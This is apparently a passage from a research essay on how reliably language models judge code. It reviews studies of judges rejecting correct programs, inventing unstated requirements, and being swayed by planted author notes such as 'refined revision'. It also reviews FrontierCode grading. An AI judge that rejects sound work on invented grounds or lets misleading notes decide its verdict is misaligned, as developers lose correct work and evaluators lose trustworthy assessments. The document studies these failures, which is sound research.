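Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied whether models can tell if a program meets a written requirement. They used over 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks and paired each correct program with a buggy version. Five models judged every program under three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, the next also asked for a short explanation, and the most detailed asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

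The table shows the results on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks. Each cell gives three error rates in per cent, first for the verdict alone, then with an explanation, then with an explanation and a fix.

| Model | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 2.4 → 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 2.4 → 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 8.5 → 7.3 → 5.5 |
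| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 14.6 → 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 17.1 → 6.7 → 6.1 |

With the most detailed prompt, every model rejected correct code more often than when it gave only a verdict. The models also accepted buggy code less often, but this didn't make up for the additional correct code they rejected. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from about 86% to 63%.

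The models gave their verdict before the explanation and the fix, so neither could have informed it. The request itself changed the verdict, probably because asking for a repair suggests that something needs repairing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reasoning before a verdict, and it doesn't count against the view that such reasoning improves checking.

GPT-4o judged each program by giving a verdict and then explaining it. A second GPT-4o checked the explanations and found 61 that contradicted the verdict. In 93% of these cases, the judge had rejected a program and then described it as correct. It might have accepted these programs if it had written the explanation first.

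The study shows a problem with comparing reasoning and direct judgment when only the reasoning judge's prompt asks for a list of faults. The difference in accuracy will then partly reflect how readily each judge rejects code. Reporting how often judges wrongly accept and wrongly reject code, as Jin and Chen do, makes such a shift visible.

They also sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In almost half of the 4,190 explanations, the models claimed a logic error, often without an example that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style or efficiency were rare, so poor style doesn't seem to have influenced the verdicts on correctness. But an explanation written after a verdict may not reveal the verdict's real cause.

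Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. On MBPP, a benchmark whose task descriptions are often a single sentence, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs even when it gave only a verdict. Someone reading such a short description could reasonably expect something that the tests don't require. This is one reason why it is harder to check whether a program meets a stated requirement than whether it passes tests.

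To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overruled the model when the original worked. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3%. Much of that improvement was expected because the tests included the benchmark's own, but it shows how far running code can replace a judge's opinion when good tests exist.

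### Correct code that is hard to maintain

In *PreMaQ*, Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) give judges good reason not to assume that correct code is also well written. They mainly develop a method for predicting, before a model writes any code, how maintainable that code will be. As a first step, they had four models attempt 2,695 Python tasks and measured the results with two automatic scores. One counts warnings from a tool that detects common signs of poor code, and the other, the maintainability index, combines the program's length and complexity.

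For 57% of the tasks, at least two of the models wrote a correct program. On those tasks, the best and worst *correct* programs differed by an average of 2.83 points out of 10 on the warnings score and 8.49 out of 100 on the maintainability index. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, had the lowest average index among correct programs, at 66.2, while the least accurate, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, had the highest, at 78.2. Qwen solved harder tasks, which tend to need longer programs, so these averages overstate the difference between the models. But Qwen also had the lowest index on HumanEval+, where all four models did well.

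A judge who knows that a program works therefore still knows little about how easy it will be to maintain. This makes groups of correct programs useful for testing the criterion-focus explanation. A judge asked which of two working programs is easier to read gets no help from a general impression that only one of them works.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for readers' opinions of code quality. The maintainability index, for example, falls as the number of lines rises. By its formula, putting six lines of code on one line would raise the score by about 17 points if nothing else changed, though most programmers would find the result harder to read. A judge could therefore match this checkable criterion perfectly without being able to assess readability.

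### Descriptions that change the verdict

Code usually reaches reviewers with comments and a message from its author describing the change, and this text can sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used the pairs from *CodeJudgeBench* and added a short note about each response without changing the code. One note described the first response as a refined revision and the second as the original draft.

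The note had little effect on easy repair tasks, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 94.4% to 97.6% when the "refined" response was correct. On hard tasks, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.6% when the "refined" response was correct and fell by 17.8 points when it was wrong. The note apparently influenced the judge most when the code itself gave little evidence of which response was correct. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs.

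Larger judges are also affected. A GPT model's accuracy on test generation dropped from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note said that the correct response included "rich formatting and engaging trivia."

These verdicts were all about correctness, which has a right answer that the judge can find in the code. Readability offers less firm evidence, so I expect a note such as "refactored for clarity" to influence judges at least as much there. Measuring a reasoning gain on readability therefore requires first removing such notes or making them the same for both programs. Otherwise, a judge that reasons may score higher because it reads the note more carefully, or lower because it discounts a note that happens to be true.

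However, removing everything except the code makes judges slightly less accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that judges chose the correct program 71.4% of the time when they saw the full response, 70.3% when they saw only the code with its comments, and 69.3% when they saw the code without comments. Comments can mislead, but they also make a program easier to read.

### Deciding whether to merge a change

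Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes closest to covering all of code review. It tests whether an AI model can write a change that a project's maintainers would accept. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task.

The new version keeps most of the first version's grading method, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The method checks most criteria by running code and uses a model to judge the rest.

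| Criterion | How FrontierCode checks it | What a model does |
|---|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Tests run on the new code | Sometimes adapts the tests to the new code |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code follows formatting rules | The project's own commands run without errors | Nothing |
| The author's new tests are useful | They run on the old code, where they must fail | Nothing |
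| The change touches only what it needs to | A program checks which files and how many lines changed | Sometimes checks where in a file the edits fall |
| The code is readable, well designed and follows conventions | A model reads the change against written criteria | Gives a score, which must reach a threshold |

Some criteria are *blockers*, which a maintainer would insist on before merging the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Blockers can include matters of design as well as checkable criteria, and a checkable criterion such as a formatting preference may not be a blocker.

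Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request doesn't state but a careful programmer would infer. If a request reports a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the program, a thorough change fixes both. A test can check this once someone has thought of it, but a judge without the test has to realize on its own that there is something to check. Pradhan and Goley's models mostly failed to do this with impossible statistics.

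FrontierCode grades models as writers of code, so it doesn't measure how much reasoning helps a judge. But its criteria would suit that purpose well, because every change comes with some that tests can check and some that they can't. The tests would supply labels for the first kind, and the maintainers could label the second. Judges would also have plenty of faults to find, since Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer when Cognition released the benchmark, reached only 45.5%. Outside researchers would need access to the tasks, but Cognition had no plans to publish those in the first version.

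### One change under several criteria

An example from the first version shows what such a comparison could reveal. The task is to write a function, LOG_WARNING, for a C++ project. The function must add the word "warning:" to a message and always print it to the error stream, the channel where programs report problems. The project must then use this function for every warning.

Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The printed output is the same as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, only the first line will be saved. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change fails.

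Suppose we ask a judge four questions about this change, with and without reasoning. The table shows the reasoning gain that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Do warnings print correctly? | Does every warning use the function? | Is the code easy to read? | Does the whole of each message go through the function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-solution | Some | Some | Little | Depends on what the judge would write |
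| Step-execution | Little, since the trace is short | Large in a big project | Little | Little |
| Criterion-focus | Little | Some | Some | Large, since the change otherwise works |
| Training-match | Large | Some, if training included whole projects | Little | Little |
| Noisy-label | Full | Full | Reduced | Full |

The table omits room-to-improve, whose predictions depend on the direct judge's accuracy. The change has no obvious effect on speed, memory use or security, so asking the judge about these would show whether reasoning leads it to report problems that don't exist, as Jin and Chen's models did by adding requirements.

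The last question separates own-solution from criterion-focus unusually well. If Opus 4.8 judged the change by comparing it with its own solution, it would find a match and approve it, and reasoning wouldn't help. A model that sends every line through the function would notice the difference. A researcher could test this by having several models write the change and then judge it. The prompt should give the judges the maintainer's rule, so that no model fails just because it doesn't know the convention. If reasoning helped the models that sent every line through the function and the models that didn't equally, they were probably not relying on their own solutions. Criterion-focus predicts a gain in both groups, because a change that works can make a good general impression even though it breaks the rule.

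The second question tests step-execution. Finding every warning means searching the whole project, so the gain from reasoning should grow with the number of files. It should mostly disappear if the prompt lists every place that prints a warning. The readability question can be used for the test of noisy labels proposed earlier, if several maintainers of the same project label the code.

Training-match is the hardest factor to isolate in code review, because the criteria that take the longest to check and have the clearest solutions are also the most familiar to the models. Comparing correctness with readability can't separate these factors, however many programs a researcher collects. Repeating Paul and colleagues' experiment with model copies trained to reason before giving a verdict could separate them.
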